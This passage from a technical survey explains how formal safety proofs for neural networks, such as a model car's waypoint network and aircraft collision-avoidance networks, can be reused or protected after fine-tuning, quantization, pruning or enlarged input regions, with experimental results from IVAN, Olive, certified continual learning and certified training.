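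A coarse f̂ absorbs more changes but may be too coarse to prove anything. When the verifier finds a counterexample for f̂ that the original network does not share, Elboher and colleagues split some merged neurons again and retry. On 90 aircraft collision-avoidance problems with a 20-hour limit, their method solved 58, compared with 35 for Marabou, the verifier they built on. On the problems that both solved, its median time was 1,045 seconds, compared with 63,671 for Marabou. The networks on which it succeeded averaged 385 neurons, more than the 310 in each original, because the method copies neurons before merging them. On 900 robustness problems, it was usually much faster than Marabou but solved fewer, 805 compared with 893.

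Later abstraction methods differ in which changes they tolerate. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) can also replace a neuron with a constant, such as its upper bound if raising the neuron's value raises the output. The abstraction then still covers the network after any change to that neuron's incoming weights, as long as the neuron's value stays below the constant. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons that have similar bounds on the given input region. If the region grows, those bounds may no longer hold, so the merged network can stop covering the original even if no weights change.

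When the region and the weights change together, Cheng and Yan propose first showing that f̂ covers f′, then using the layer-bound or Lipschitz condition to extend the proof about f̂ to the larger region. This is sound only if f̂ also covers f′ on the added inputs. The merging rules of Elboher and colleagues guarantee this wherever the network's inputs are non-negative, because their comparison doesn't depend on a particular region.

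### Repairing a layer whose bounds fail

Suppose one layer of the fine-tuned network sends some points of Sᵢ outside Sᵢ₊₁, while every other check succeeds. Cheng and Yan repair the chain in three steps:

1. Replace Sᵢ₊₁ with a larger set S′ᵢ₊₁ that contains everything the changed layer can produce from Sᵢ.
2. Push the larger set forward through the following layers, computing a new set at each one.
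3. After each layer, check whether the result lies inside the old bounds. If it does, stop, because the remaining links have already passed.

If the old proof fails at layer 8 of a twenty-layer network and the values are back inside the old bounds at layer 11, the repair covers four layers. Inactive ReLUs can also help by removing part of the amount by which values exceed the old bounds.

If the values never return to the old bounds, the engineer has to use an ordinary verifier on what remains. Even then, the verifier only has to deal with the points in S′ᵢ₊₁ that lie outside Sᵢ₊₁, because points inside Sᵢ₊₁ are already known to lead to safe outputs. These extra points matter only if some input in the region can produce them.

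In the worst case, the failure occurs at the first layer and the excess lasts through the final layer. No part of the proof can then be reused, and the whole network may have to be verified again, in addition to the time already spent on the failed checks. This can realistically happen after ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every layer at once, whereas the repair procedure assumes that only one layer has failed.

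Pham and Sun developed the same idea further in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024). They attach the layer bounds to the network as a certificate that anyone can check one layer at a time. For one collision-avoidance property, the certificate shows that the score for label 0 is at most 1.7532 and the score for label 2 is at least 2.0411. The network therefore never picks label 0 in the situation the property describes, and the slack between the two bounds is about 0.29.

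When retraining breaks a link, Pham and Sun first try to loosen the bound at that layer. They use Craig interpolation, a technique from logic, to look for an intermediate condition that the changed layer satisfies and that is still strong enough to prove the following layers. If no such condition exists, they adjust the weights, which changes the network as well as its proof.

### The model-car experiment

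Cheng and Yan tested the reuse of layer bounds on the one-tenth-scale car described earlier. They first trained the network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. They then replaced its last layer with one that outputs the waypoint number and trained it on hand-labelled images from the track.

The proof started after the frozen convolutional layers and used the recorded ranges of those layers' outputs (features) as its input region. Cheng and Yan enlarged these ranges as the car drove and made new versions of the network by repeatedly fine-tuning the later layers.

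Cheng and Yan used the verifier ReluVal, which computes bounds by symbolic interval analysis, a method related to linear bound propagation. They split the verified layers into two parts and stored the bounds at the split. When the region grew, the verifier could stop after the first part if the values at the split stayed within the stored bounds. When the weights changed, it checked both parts in parallel. The experiment did not test the Lipschitz condition or network abstraction.

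All the reuse attempts succeeded. The table gives the time they took as a share of the original verification time. For changed weights, Cheng and Yan counted only the slower of the two parallel parts, so the last column doubles their figure to give the maximum combined time for both parts.

| Case | Larger region | Changed weights, slower part | Changed weights, upper limit for both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
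| 1 | 5.27% | 37.52% | 75.04% |
| 2 | 0.72% | 4.19% | 8.38% |
| 3 | 0.16% | 4.68% | 9.36% |
| 4 | 1.34% | 8.52% | 17.04% |

Reuse was 19 to 625 times as fast as the original proof for larger regions, and 2.7 to 24 times as fast for changed weights if a second machine was available. This difference would be expected, since new weights can affect both parts while a larger region may leave the second part untouched. Cheng and Yan say the result in case 1 was weak because the first network was already quick to verify, so splitting it saved little time.

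These percentages can't be carried over to a full perception network, because the proof left out the convolutional layers, which contain many of an image network's neurons. A first layer with 64 filters that each produce a 112 × 112 map has 802,816 neurons. A proof that started from the pixels would have to cover such layers before it reached any stored bounds.

Cheng and Yan also report only percentages, so the original proofs might have taken seconds or days. They don't give the number of verified neurons or explain how they ensured that ReluVal's bounds formed a chain from the whole stored set. Four successes on one track don't show how often reuse fails or how long a failed attempt takes.

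The proof also depends on new images staying inside the recorded region. In their earlier work on the Audi network, Cheng and colleagues accepted such proofs only with a monitor that warns in the running car whenever a feature leaves its range. Computing a guaranteed region from all possible pixel values did not work as an alternative, because that region included images without any texture, and the verifier always found counterexamples among them.

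Even the recorded ranges were often too loose, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also had to record the smallest and largest difference between the values of neighbouring neurons. They could then prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, but not that it never suggests going straight. These extra limits make the region smaller and the proof easier, but they also make new images more likely to fall outside the region.

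### Verifying again at every step

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, applied similar ideas to a system that changes while it runs. At each time step, they verify the current network only on a small region around the current data, and use the previous step's result to speed this up.

Their verifier splits the input region into pieces, called branches. In their experiments this took up to 99.4% of the time, so the most basic saving is to keep the old branches. One of their examples behaves like the function

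f(x) = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x)

with a safe output set of [−2, 12]. On the region [−5, 3], interval propagation gives outputs from 0 to 13, which is too wide. After a split at −1, the two branches give [2, 10] and [0, 5], and both are safe.

Now let the region grow to [−6, 3]. Wei and Liu have three ways to save work:

- **Keep the branches.** The branch [−1, 3] hasn't changed and needs no new check. Only [−6, −1] does, and its outputs lie in [2, 12].
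- **Prove more than necessary in advance.** If the verifier has already proved the wider branch [−6, 0], whose outputs lie in [0, 12], then [−6, −1] is covered.
- **Use a Lipschitz constant.** The function changes at most twice as fast as its input, and the branch has grown by 1, so its old outputs [2, 10] can spread to at most [0, 12].

The Lipschitz test applies Cheng and Yan's condition to each branch separately. For a safe set defined by linear limits, the permitted enlargement is the smallest distance from the branch's old output bounds to any limit, divided by the Lipschitz constant. The verifier can compute this when it first checks the branch.

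Wei and Liu handle changed weights with an interval network, in which each weight is a range instead of a number. If the weight −2 in the example becomes the range from −2.1 to −1.9, the outputs on [−5, −1] reach at most 10.5, which is still safe. A single proof then covers every network whose weights stay within the ranges.

Slack used up by one kind of change isn't available for the other. The example tolerates either the larger region or the weight −2.1, but with both, the input −6 gives an output of 12.6, which is a real violation.

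Wei and Liu tested these methods on a network that predicts a person's movements from nine velocity values. The network had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The verifier used 250 branches over 100 time steps. Coverage is the share of randomly chosen inputs that fall in a proved branch.

| Change at each step | No reuse | Old branches kept | All applicable methods | Coverage, no reuse → all methods |
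|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 11.23 s | 2.44 s | 0.95 s | 99.93% → 97.01% |
| All weights | 11.55 s | 3.90 s | 0.43 s | 93.70% → 93.14% |
| Last layer only | 11.40 s | 3.94 s | 0.12 s | 94.38% → 93.67% |

The largest gain, a factor of about 94, came when only the last layer changed. The bounds for all earlier layers then stay valid, so the verifier can start from those for the last unchanged layer. When all weights changed, the gain was a factor of 27. Each update was very small, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a largest change of about 0.0005 per step, and the interval network allowed changes five times as large.

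Most of these runs did not produce a full safety proof, because coverage below 100% means that part of the region remained unproved. When the weights changed, the proofs were incomplete even without reuse. When the region changed, keeping the branches and adding the Lipschitz test took 1.44 seconds and covered every sampled input. Proving wider branches in advance lowered the coverage, because wider branches have looser bounds.

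The savings were smaller for images. Wei and Liu darkened a picture one brightness step at a time and checked whether a classifier tolerated changes of up to two steps per pixel. Keeping the branches reduced verification time from 64.0 to 36.9 seconds. They couldn't use the Lipschitz test or the wider branches because both start from a branch proved safe, and the verifier found violations in some. When the weights changed instead of the picture, the time fell from 74.8 to 7.8 seconds.

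Interval networks also become less precise as they grow. If each weight may vary by 0.0025 in either direction, the range of a neuron with 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1 widens by up to 25 on each side. Wei and Liu used interval arithmetic to calculate these ranges. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends linear bound propagation, which keeps track of how neurons depend on each other, to weights that lie in intervals. The extension is difficult because a weight whose interval includes zero may be positive or negative, so the verifier can't tell in advance whether to use a neuron's upper or lower linear bound.

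## Can the search behind an exact proof be used again after the weights change?

Branch and bound bounds each subproblem separately, so it does not normally leave behind the chain of layer bounds that Cheng and Yan's method needs. But it does leave a record of which neurons the verifier split and how much each split improved the bound. A small update usually changes a network's behavior little, so the same splits are likely to work again. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a verifier that uses this record.

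### Starting from the old tree

IVAN stores the search as a tree. The root is the whole problem, and every split adds two branches, one for each state of the chosen neuron. The leaves are the subproblems that the verifier proved without splitting further. The tree lists neurons and their states but no weights, so a verifier can apply it to any network with the same layers.

Ugare and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and four ReLUs, r₁ to r₄. The property is that the output o satisfies o + 14 ≥ 0. For the whole problem, the verifier can show only that o + 14 is at least −7, so it has to split the problem. The finished tree has nine subproblems, four that were split and five leaves, so the proof takes nine bounding calls. After some of the weights change, proving the property from scratch takes nine calls again.

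IVAN can shorten the second proof in three ways:

1. **Start from the leaves.** The four subproblems that needed a split the first time will probably need one again. IVAN skips them and bounds only the five leaves, all of which pass in the example.
2. **Remove splits that helped little.** The split on r₁, at the top of the tree, turned out to be the least effective. Without it the tree has only three leaves, and IVAN proves the new network in three calls.
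3. **Reorder the remaining splits.** If a leaf fails on the new network, IVAN splits it further and favours neurons whose splits worked well in the old proof. The three-leaf tree needs no further splits. Reordering alone, starting from the root, would have taken five calls.

IVAN scores a split by how much it improved the bound in the worse of the two halves. Suppose a subproblem with a bound of −7 splits into halves with bounds of −6.8 and −1. The score is only 0.2, because one half is almost as hard as the original. If the score is below a threshold θ, IVAN removes the split. It keeps the later splits from the harder half, here the one at −6.8, and discards those from the other.

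In the example, IVAN discards the branch where r₁ is active and keeps the splits from the branch where it is inactive. This doesn't leave any inputs unchecked, because the three remaining subproblems no longer assume anything about r₁ and so cover both cases. However, each is larger than before and may be harder to bound.

For further splits, IVAN combines the verifier's usual score for a neuron, H, with the average improvement that the neuron's splits produced in the old proof, H_obs:

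new score = αH + (1 − α)(H_obs − θ).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the old experience counts. On one digit classifier, reordering alone worked best with α = 0.25 and θ = 0.01. With θ = 0, which means poor splits are never penalized, reordering gave no speed-up.

### Every leaf is bounded again

IVAN reuses only the list of cases, or leaves, from the old proof. It bounds every leaf again with the new weights and reports a proof only if all of them pass. The leaves cover every input whatever the weights are, because each split includes both states of a neuron. A bug in the old verifier, or leaves taken from an unrelated network with the same layers, might waste a lot of time but could not make IVAN report a false proof, as long as its own bounding method is sound. IVAN is also complete, because it can keep splitting a leaf that fails.

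Starting from the leaves still takes at least one call per leaf. A tree with L leaves has L − 1 other subproblems, so if the new network would have needed the same tree anyway, this reduces the calls from 2L − 1 to L, a saving of just under half. Larger savings require removing leaves or choosing better splits.

### How far the weights may move

Ugare and colleagues prove that the old tree is enough for the new network if the update changes only the last layer and the changes are small. Write the property as c·y ≥ 0, where y is the output and c is a fixed vector. The condition is

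‖E‖ ≤ m / (‖c‖ η).

Here E contains the changes to the weights, and ‖E‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The slack m is the lowest bound on any leaf in the old proof, and η is the greatest length the verifier's bounds allow for the vector of values entering the last layer. The condition works because the new weights can shift c·y by at most ‖c‖ ‖E‖ η, which the condition limits to m.

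This condition is strict for the waypoint network. Suppose the old proof has a slack of 0.02 and 100 neurons, each with a value between 0 and 1, feed the output. Then η is at most 10 and ‖c‖ is 1, so ‖E‖ may be at most 0.002. If all 100 weights move by the same amount, each may move by at most 0.0002. The largest change in one of Wei and Liu's training steps was about 0.0005. If every weight moved that far, ‖E‖ would be 0.005, about 2.5 times the limit.

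An update that breaks the condition may still be verified with the old tree, because the effects of different weight changes partly cancel. The theorem doesn't cover changes to earlier layers, or the removal and reordering of splits. For ordinary fine-tuning and quantization, the evidence for IVAN is therefore experimental.

### What IVAN saved

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on five image classifiers and on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each. The main updates converted the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, and the 8-bit conversion changes them more. As a stress test, they also randomly changed every weight in the image classifiers by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table shows IVAN's speedup over the same verifier starting from scratch, so a value below 1 means reuse was slower.

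| Image classifier | Neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, basic | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

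IVAN's geometric mean speed-up was 2.4 times on the image classifiers and 3.8 times on the aircraft networks. For the aircraft networks, the baseline verifier splits input ranges instead of neurons, and IVAN reuses the resulting tree in the same way. These savings are smaller than most in the model-car experiment, but IVAN proved properties of whole networks, including the convolutional layers.

The largest speed-up was 43-fold, on a digit problem that took 75.54 seconds from scratch and 1.73 seconds with IVAN. The full search had 345 subproblems, but after removing poor splits, IVAN had to bound only 14 leaves. Easy problems gained nothing or became slightly slower, because storing the tree takes some time. This has little effect on the total time, since the 83 problems with the smallest speed-ups on the same network took 16.27 seconds altogether.

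Reusing the tree unchanged is less reliable. For the wide photograph network with 8-bit weights, it ran at 0.75 times the speed of a fresh proof, while reordering alone was 1.62 times as fast. A poor split near the top of an old tree can double the work below it. This probably also explains why IVAN was slower than a fresh proof on four of the five networks after 10% random changes. Ugare and colleagues note that even the 2% changes alter a network more overall than quantization, pruning or fine-tuning typically does.

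### Checking suspicious cases first

An update can also introduce a violation, and then it matters which leaf the verifier checks first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (2025), use the old tree to choose the order. Their method, Olive, looks at two things:

- **Depth.** A leaf that took many splits to reach involves less approximation, so a counterexample that the verifier proposes there is more likely to be real.
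- **The old bound.** A lower bound suggests that the old network came closer to a violation in that part of the problem.

Oliva, the from-scratch verifier by Zhang and colleagues, uses the same two signals but has to collect them during the search, whereas Olive has them at the start.

The greedy version of Olive takes the deepest leaf first and uses the lower bound to break ties. The balanced version uses Monte Carlo tree search to spend some time on less suspicious leaves, in case the old tree is misleading. In one small example, the greedy version kept searching the wrong branch and needed six bounding calls, while the balanced version found a counterexample in four.

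Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 problems from 15 updated image classifiers. They updated the networks by storing weights as 8-bit integers or by pruning 0.1% to 12% of them, and chose problems whose old trees were reasonably large, mostly with 100 to 500 subproblems. For Olive's balanced version, the average speed-up over ordinary branch and bound ranged from 1.7 to 36, depending on the updated network, with a median of 2.8 across the 15 networks. For IVAN, it ranged from 1.6 to 3.6, with a median of 1.9.

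Olive's advantage over IVAN came mainly from properties that the updated network violated. For properties that held, the two methods took about the same time. Within the 1,000-second limit, IVAN solved more of the problems that ordinary branch and bound could not finish, 105 compared with 85 for balanced Olive. Olive is therefore most useful when a developer suspects that an update has broken something.

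Reuse stopped working abruptly when the pruned network differed too much from the original. On two photograph classifiers, IVAN was 1.7 and 1.8 times as fast as a fresh proof after 3% pruning. After 7% pruning, IVAN and both versions of Olive took about 14 times as long as a fresh proof on one network and 8 times as long on the other. After 12%, they took 50 and 33 times as long. But reuse still worked well on the digit classifiers after 12% pruning, so the limit varies between networks. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to tell in advance whether two networks are similar enough for reuse.

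For networks that were already unsafe before the update, *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) proposes starting in the leaf that contained the old counterexample. If the update is small, an input with the same pattern of active neurons may still violate the property. If none does, the solver returns to the other leaves.

These results may also not carry over fully to other hardware. IVAN's tests ran on a 64-core processor and Olive's on 60 virtual processors, and in most cases a linear-programming solver computed the bounds. A GPU verifier bounds many subproblems in parallel, so skipping some of them may save less time.

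### Reusing learned conflicts

A verifier also derives facts about the network during its search. One kind is a conflict, a combination of neuron states that no input in the region with an unsafe output can produce. Either no input in the region produces those states together, or every input that does has a safe output. The cutting plane δ₂ ≤ δ₁ from the tiny branch-and-bound example rules out one such conflict, in which the first neuron is inactive and the second is active.

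Shorter conflicts are more useful because they rule out more cases. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) shortens them by removing any state that follows from the others.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, carry conflicts over from one verification problem to the next. They prove that this is sound under three conditions:

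- The network is the same.
- The new input region lies inside the old one.
- Every output that counts as unsafe in the new problem also counted as unsafe in the old one.

The conflict still holds in the new problem because any input that contradicted it there would also contradict it in the old problem, where the verifier had already shown that no such input exists.

The verifier passes the conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all be met. Suppose one conflict consists of neurons 1 and 2 being active and neuron 3 being inactive. If all three states hold in a subproblem, the verifier can skip that subproblem. If neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is still undecided, the verifier can fix neuron 3 as active without trying the inactive case.

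In the first test, Elsaleh and colleagues looked for the largest neighbourhood of a handwritten digit within which the label stays the same. The search tries many neighbourhood sizes around one image, and the verifier can reuse conflicts from every larger size it has tried. Reusing them cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times, and the verifier solved 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit, up from 160.

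The second test used 491 problems about spacecraft docking. Whenever a problem timed out, the verifier cut the input region in half and passed the conflicts on to both halves. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up.

Conflict reuse does not directly help with either update that Cheng and Yan consider, because fine-tuning changes the network and domain enlargement expands the region rather than shrinking it. A property proved on a region also holds on any smaller region inside it, so conflicts are useful mainly when a proof attempt has failed or timed out and the engineer tries a smaller region. An engineer who expects the region to grow could also collect conflicts on a wider region in advance, since they would remain valid for every later region inside it.

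The networks of known size used to test IVAN, Olive and conflict reuse have between 300 and 9,508 neurons. Driving networks can have millions, as Cheng and colleagues note in their work on the Audi network.

### Why cutting planes can become false

A cutting plane has to hold for every actual input in the region. Shrinking the region only removes inputs, so the cut stays valid, but enlarging it can add inputs that violate the cut, as happened earlier with δ₂ ≤ δ₁.

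New weights can have the same effect without any change to the region. In the tiny network, the first neuron receives z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and the second receives z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7. If fine-tuning lowers the 6 to 5.5, the second neuron still can't be active while the first is inactive. But if it lowers the 6 to 5.2, the old inequality excludes the real input (1.7, 1), which gives z₁ = −0.1 and z₂ = 0.5.

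A cut is therefore riskier to keep than a split, because it can become false when the weights change or the region grows. A split only divides the inputs into two groups, which is possible for any weights and any region. To keep a cut, the verifier has to check it on the added inputs if the region grows, and on the whole region if the weights change.

The same problem arises with general-purpose solvers. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses mixed-integer programming, as Cheng and Yan did for their exact check. Each linear constraint has coefficients on one side and a constant on the other. If only the constants change, the solver can keep each subproblem's bound as a formula in those constants. For example, if the formula lowers the bound by 3 for each unit increase in a constant, raising that constant by 0.1 lowers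 the bound by at most 0.3, so a leaf with a slack of 0.5 remains proved.

New weights change the coefficients in the constraints. The solver can still keep its search tree, but it has to recompute the bounds, and the old cuts may no longer be valid. A larger region can also change coefficients, because the constraints for an unstable ReLU contain its limits l and h, which may widen with the region. Bosman and colleagues warn that the solver may then have to reopen subproblems it had ruled out.

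They report that reusing solver information greatly reduced the running time in most cases, including some where the network had changed. It also solved problems that had timed out when run from scratch. However, they used the open-source solver SYMPHONY and don't regard their baseline as state of the art. Ugare and colleagues tried the commercial solver Gurobi's built-in version of this feature and found no significant speed-up.

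### Bounding the change in the output

Differential verification compares the two networks directly. The verifier looks for a number ε such that

|f′(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D_in.

If the old proof has at least ε of slack, the new network is also safe. For the waypoint network, a proof that the old output lies between 0.37 and 0.63 allows the output to change by up to 0.02. The same ε applies to any property of that output the old network satisfies on D_in with at least ε of slack, so a developer with fifty such proofs might need to compare the two networks only once.

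Bounding each network separately and subtracting the results would give a much larger ε than necessary. Suppose a neuron computes 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂ before the update and 0.81x₁ + 0.49x₂ afterwards, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Each version ranges from 0 to 1.3, so the ranges allow a difference of up to 1.3. Subtracting the formulas first gives 0.01x₁ − 0.01x₂, which is at most 0.01 in size.

The verifier repeats this calculation at each layer. If a and a′ are the values entering a neuron in the old and new networks, and w and w′ are its weights, the weighted sum changes by

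w′·(a′ − a) + (w′ − w)·a.

The first term carries forward the differences from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of this neuron's new weights. A ReLU never increases the difference between two values, but the bound can still grow quickly with depth. If every layer doubled the difference, a difference of 0.01 would grow to about 10 after ten layers.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) demonstrates the gain in precision with two identical networks that receive the same input. (A zonotope is a set whose description records how several values depend on the same underlying variables.) Tracking the difference between the networks' values gives exactly zero at the output, which proves that the networks are equivalent, while analyzing them separately accumulates errors. The method also applies to global robustness, where one network receives two nearby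 inputs.

Compression is an obvious use, because a pruned or quantized network is supposed to behave like the original. *SimCert* (2026) tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer, but its certificate is probabilistic, so it doesn't replace a proof for every input. *Revisiting Differential Verification* examines which kinds of equivalence this approach can prove efficiently for networks that have been pruned and then retrained.

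Reusing the old proof also requires enough slack in its bounds. Branch and bound stops working on a leaf as soon as its bound proves the property, so the lowest bound in the tree may be barely above zero. A developer who expects updates can create more slack by having the verifier initially prove a narrower output range than safety requires.

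## Can an update be constrained so that the old proof still holds?

With the methods described so far, engineers train the new network and then check how much of the old proof still applies. But if they know beforehand which weight changes are safe, they can confine training to those changes, and the updated network needs no new proof for the old inputs.

Wei and Liu's interval networks already let one proof cover every network whose weights stay within given ranges. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for the widest safe ranges and then keep the weights within them during training.

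### A safe region of weights

They call such a region a locally invariant domain. Let θ stand for all the network's weights and biases, and let φ(θ, x, y) be 0 if the network gives the correct answer y for input x and 1 if it doesn't. A connected set T that contains the current θ is a locally invariant domain if

for all θ′ in T: the average of φ(θ′, x, y) over the old data is at most δ.

With δ = 0.05, every network in T is at least 95% accurate on the old task. If the current weights meet this limit, they form such a set on their own, but that set permits no updates. The aim is therefore to find the largest such set. Searching over sets of any shape is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict T to simple shapes such as zonotopes or boxes. A box gives each weight its own range.

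For boxes, the method works as follows:

1. Give every weight a range around its current value.
2. Run interval propagation with ranges for the weights as well as for the neurons. This gives an upper bound, φ̄(T), on the average error of any network in the box, at no more than four times the cost of running the network normally.
3. Adjust the ranges to increase size(T) + λ(δ − φ̄(T)). The penalty factor λ rises while the bound exceeds δ, which pushes the ranges back in.
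4. Compute the guarantee for the finished box separately, because step 3 uses a smoothed version of accuracy and can end slightly over the limit.
5. During later training, move any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest end. This is called projection.

The guarantee holds for any training method and any new data because it depends only on the final weights. To protect several earlier tasks, the weights have to stay inside each task's box at the same time.

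The largest box may not be the most useful. Suppose the waypoint output is a weighted sum of two neurons, one with values from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 0.01, and the old proof has a slack of 0.02. If the two weights may move by r₁ and r₂, the output moves by at most r₁ + 0.01r₂. The largest box that keeps this within 0.02 has r₁ = 0.01 and r₂ = 1. If training raises the first weight from 0.50 to 0.53, projection returns it to 0.51. The second weight has a hundred times as much room, but moving it has little effect on the output.

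Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues had the same problem. Their search tended to widen the ranges of unimportant weights and leave the decisive weights almost fixed. The most useful boxes appeared early, so they saved boxes during the search. A sample of the next task's data helped much more. In one test on handwritten digits, it raised average accuracy on the second task from 20% to 73%, although results varied widely between runs. Without such a sample, the best result was 39%. A developer who has already collected the failures to be corrected would have such a sample.

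The guarantee covers average accuracy, which is weaker than the safety property discussed in the rest of this report. A network that is right on 95% of images could still misclassify every image of a pedestrian at night. The average is also measured on a sample, so the guarantee needs a margin for sampling error. With 10,000 held-out examples, the accuracy guaranteed across the box must be at least 91.5% on the sample to give 99% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 90%. One could instead require every input in D_in to give an output in D_out, but the interval bounds would then have to cover ranges of both inputs and weights, so they would loosen faster.

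### What the constraint costs

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran their tests on small networks or small parts of large ones. For digits, they used a network with two convolutional layers, which learned five tasks of two digits each. For photographs, they used ResNet18 but retrained only the part after its image-processing layers. For text, they retrained one linear layer on top of a frozen language model.

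The constrained networks were generally competitive in accuracy with methods that reduce forgetting but guarantee nothing. In the photograph test closest to driving, the task was always to decide whether a picture showed an animal, but new kinds of pictures were added over time. The constrained networks were more accurate on average than the alternatives in this test, although their guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the alternatives achieved. When each task added new classes of photograph, every method performed poorly.

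Learning two digit tasks took 43.2 seconds, compared with 16.1 for ordinary training. Finding the box took 12.9 seconds, less than half of the extra time. An earlier method, from *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022), took 70.1 seconds. It starts with wide ranges and shrinks them until the network is accurate enough. *HINT* (2024) generates the ranges with a second network, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues consider it not strictly sound, because nothing firmly limits how that second network changes.

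Depth is a bigger obstacle than time because interval bounds loosen from layer to layer, which can leave the early layers of a deep network with almost no room to change.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, apply the method to networks that choose actions, with the stricter requirement that the network choose a safe action in every state where some action is dangerous. They tested it on small grid worlds, including a frozen lake with holes. After unconstrained retraining on a new layout, the network stayed out of the holes on the old layout in only 10% of runs. With the constraint, it did so in every run and still mastered the new layout. However, the method has to list every dangerous state, which is possible on a 4 × 4 grid but not for camera images.

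### Protecting a proof during retraining

Pham and Sun, whose layer-by-layer certificates came up earlier, don't compute a safe region in advance. They steer retraining towards networks that keep the certificates, then check the result. Their method adds three steps to ordinary retraining:

- **Rehearsal.** Sample a few inputs from each certified region, label them with the old network and add them to the training data.
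- **Penalty.** Penalise the network during training when these inputs produce values outside the old layer bounds.
- **Clipping.** If a certificate fails and the verifier can't prove the property again, adjust individual neurons to fit the bounds.

Suppose a neuron's value must stay between 0 and 5, and after retraining its weighted sum ranges from −1 to 3 before the bias is added. Any bias from 1 to 2 works, and Pham and Sun choose the midpoint, 1.5. If the sum's range were wider than 5, no bias would work, and they would have to loosen the bounds first.

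The tests covered aircraft collision avoidance, classifying digits and photographs, and predicting income. The digit and photograph networks first learned five classes and then five more, so their accuracy before and after retraining was measured on different tasks.

| Network | Properties kept, ordinary retraining | Properties kept, certified method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, ordinary | Accuracy after, certified |
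|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (42 networks) | 37 of 42 | 42 of 42 | 89.6% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Digits | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 98.8% | 46.9% | 74.7% |
| Photographs | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 65.3% | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Income | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 84.8% | 81.9% | 82.6% |

Rehearsal alone preserved every property except that of one aircraft network. Only that network needed clipping, which reduced its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. The extra steps added little training time, for example about half a minute to seven and a half minutes for the photographs.

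The certificates did not preserve accuracy on inputs they didn't cover. In another test, Pham and Sun trained a network on the digits 0 and 1, then added two more digits in each of four rounds. All 25 original certificates still held, but the final network recognised none of the digits from 2 to 7, because neither the certificates nor the last round's training data included them. Keeping 20% of the old training data raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 89.5%. A developer of driving systems would presumably keep its old images anyway.

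### Freezing the early layers

A simpler way to limit an update is to freeze the early layers permanently, as Cheng and Yan did with their model car. Later proofs can then all start from the same features and use the same input region.

Later training can't recover information that the frozen layers discard. If those layers produce the same features for an image of a closed ramp and an image of an open one, every later version of the network will give both images the same output. Freezing therefore suits updates that change how the network uses its features, but rules out upgrades to the vision encoder like those Tesla has released.

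One compromise, used by Pham and Sun, is to add new neurons that take the old neurons' outputs as input but don't feed back into them. If the old weights are also fixed, the old outputs stay exactly the same. Even then, a property such as "this image is still classified as a 3" must be checked again when the network gains new classes, because a new class could have the highest score. Pham and Sun, however, allow small changes to the old weights because old features can become outdated.

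### Training the network to be easy to verify

Developers can also make each new proof cheaper by training the network for it. In certified training, the verifier's bounds become part of what training optimises. A common form minimises

κ × (loss on the image itself) + (1 − κ) × (worst loss allowed by interval propagation),

where the loss measures how wrong the output is, and κ falls during training so that the second term gains weight. The network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow, which leaves fewer unstable neurons to split. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) trained for stable neurons directly and made exact verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the gains from ordinary ways of simplifying a network.

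This makes networks less accurate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares certified training with adversarial training, which trains on the most harmful image changes an attack can find. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and the share of 500 test images for which a verifier proved robustness within ten minutes per image.

| Images and permitted change per pixel | Accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy, certified | Proved, adversarial | Proved, certified |
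|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2% | 81.6% | 1.2% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2% | 55.1% | 0% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2% | 43.8% | 17.4% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 40.3% | 28.2% | 0% | 5.6% |

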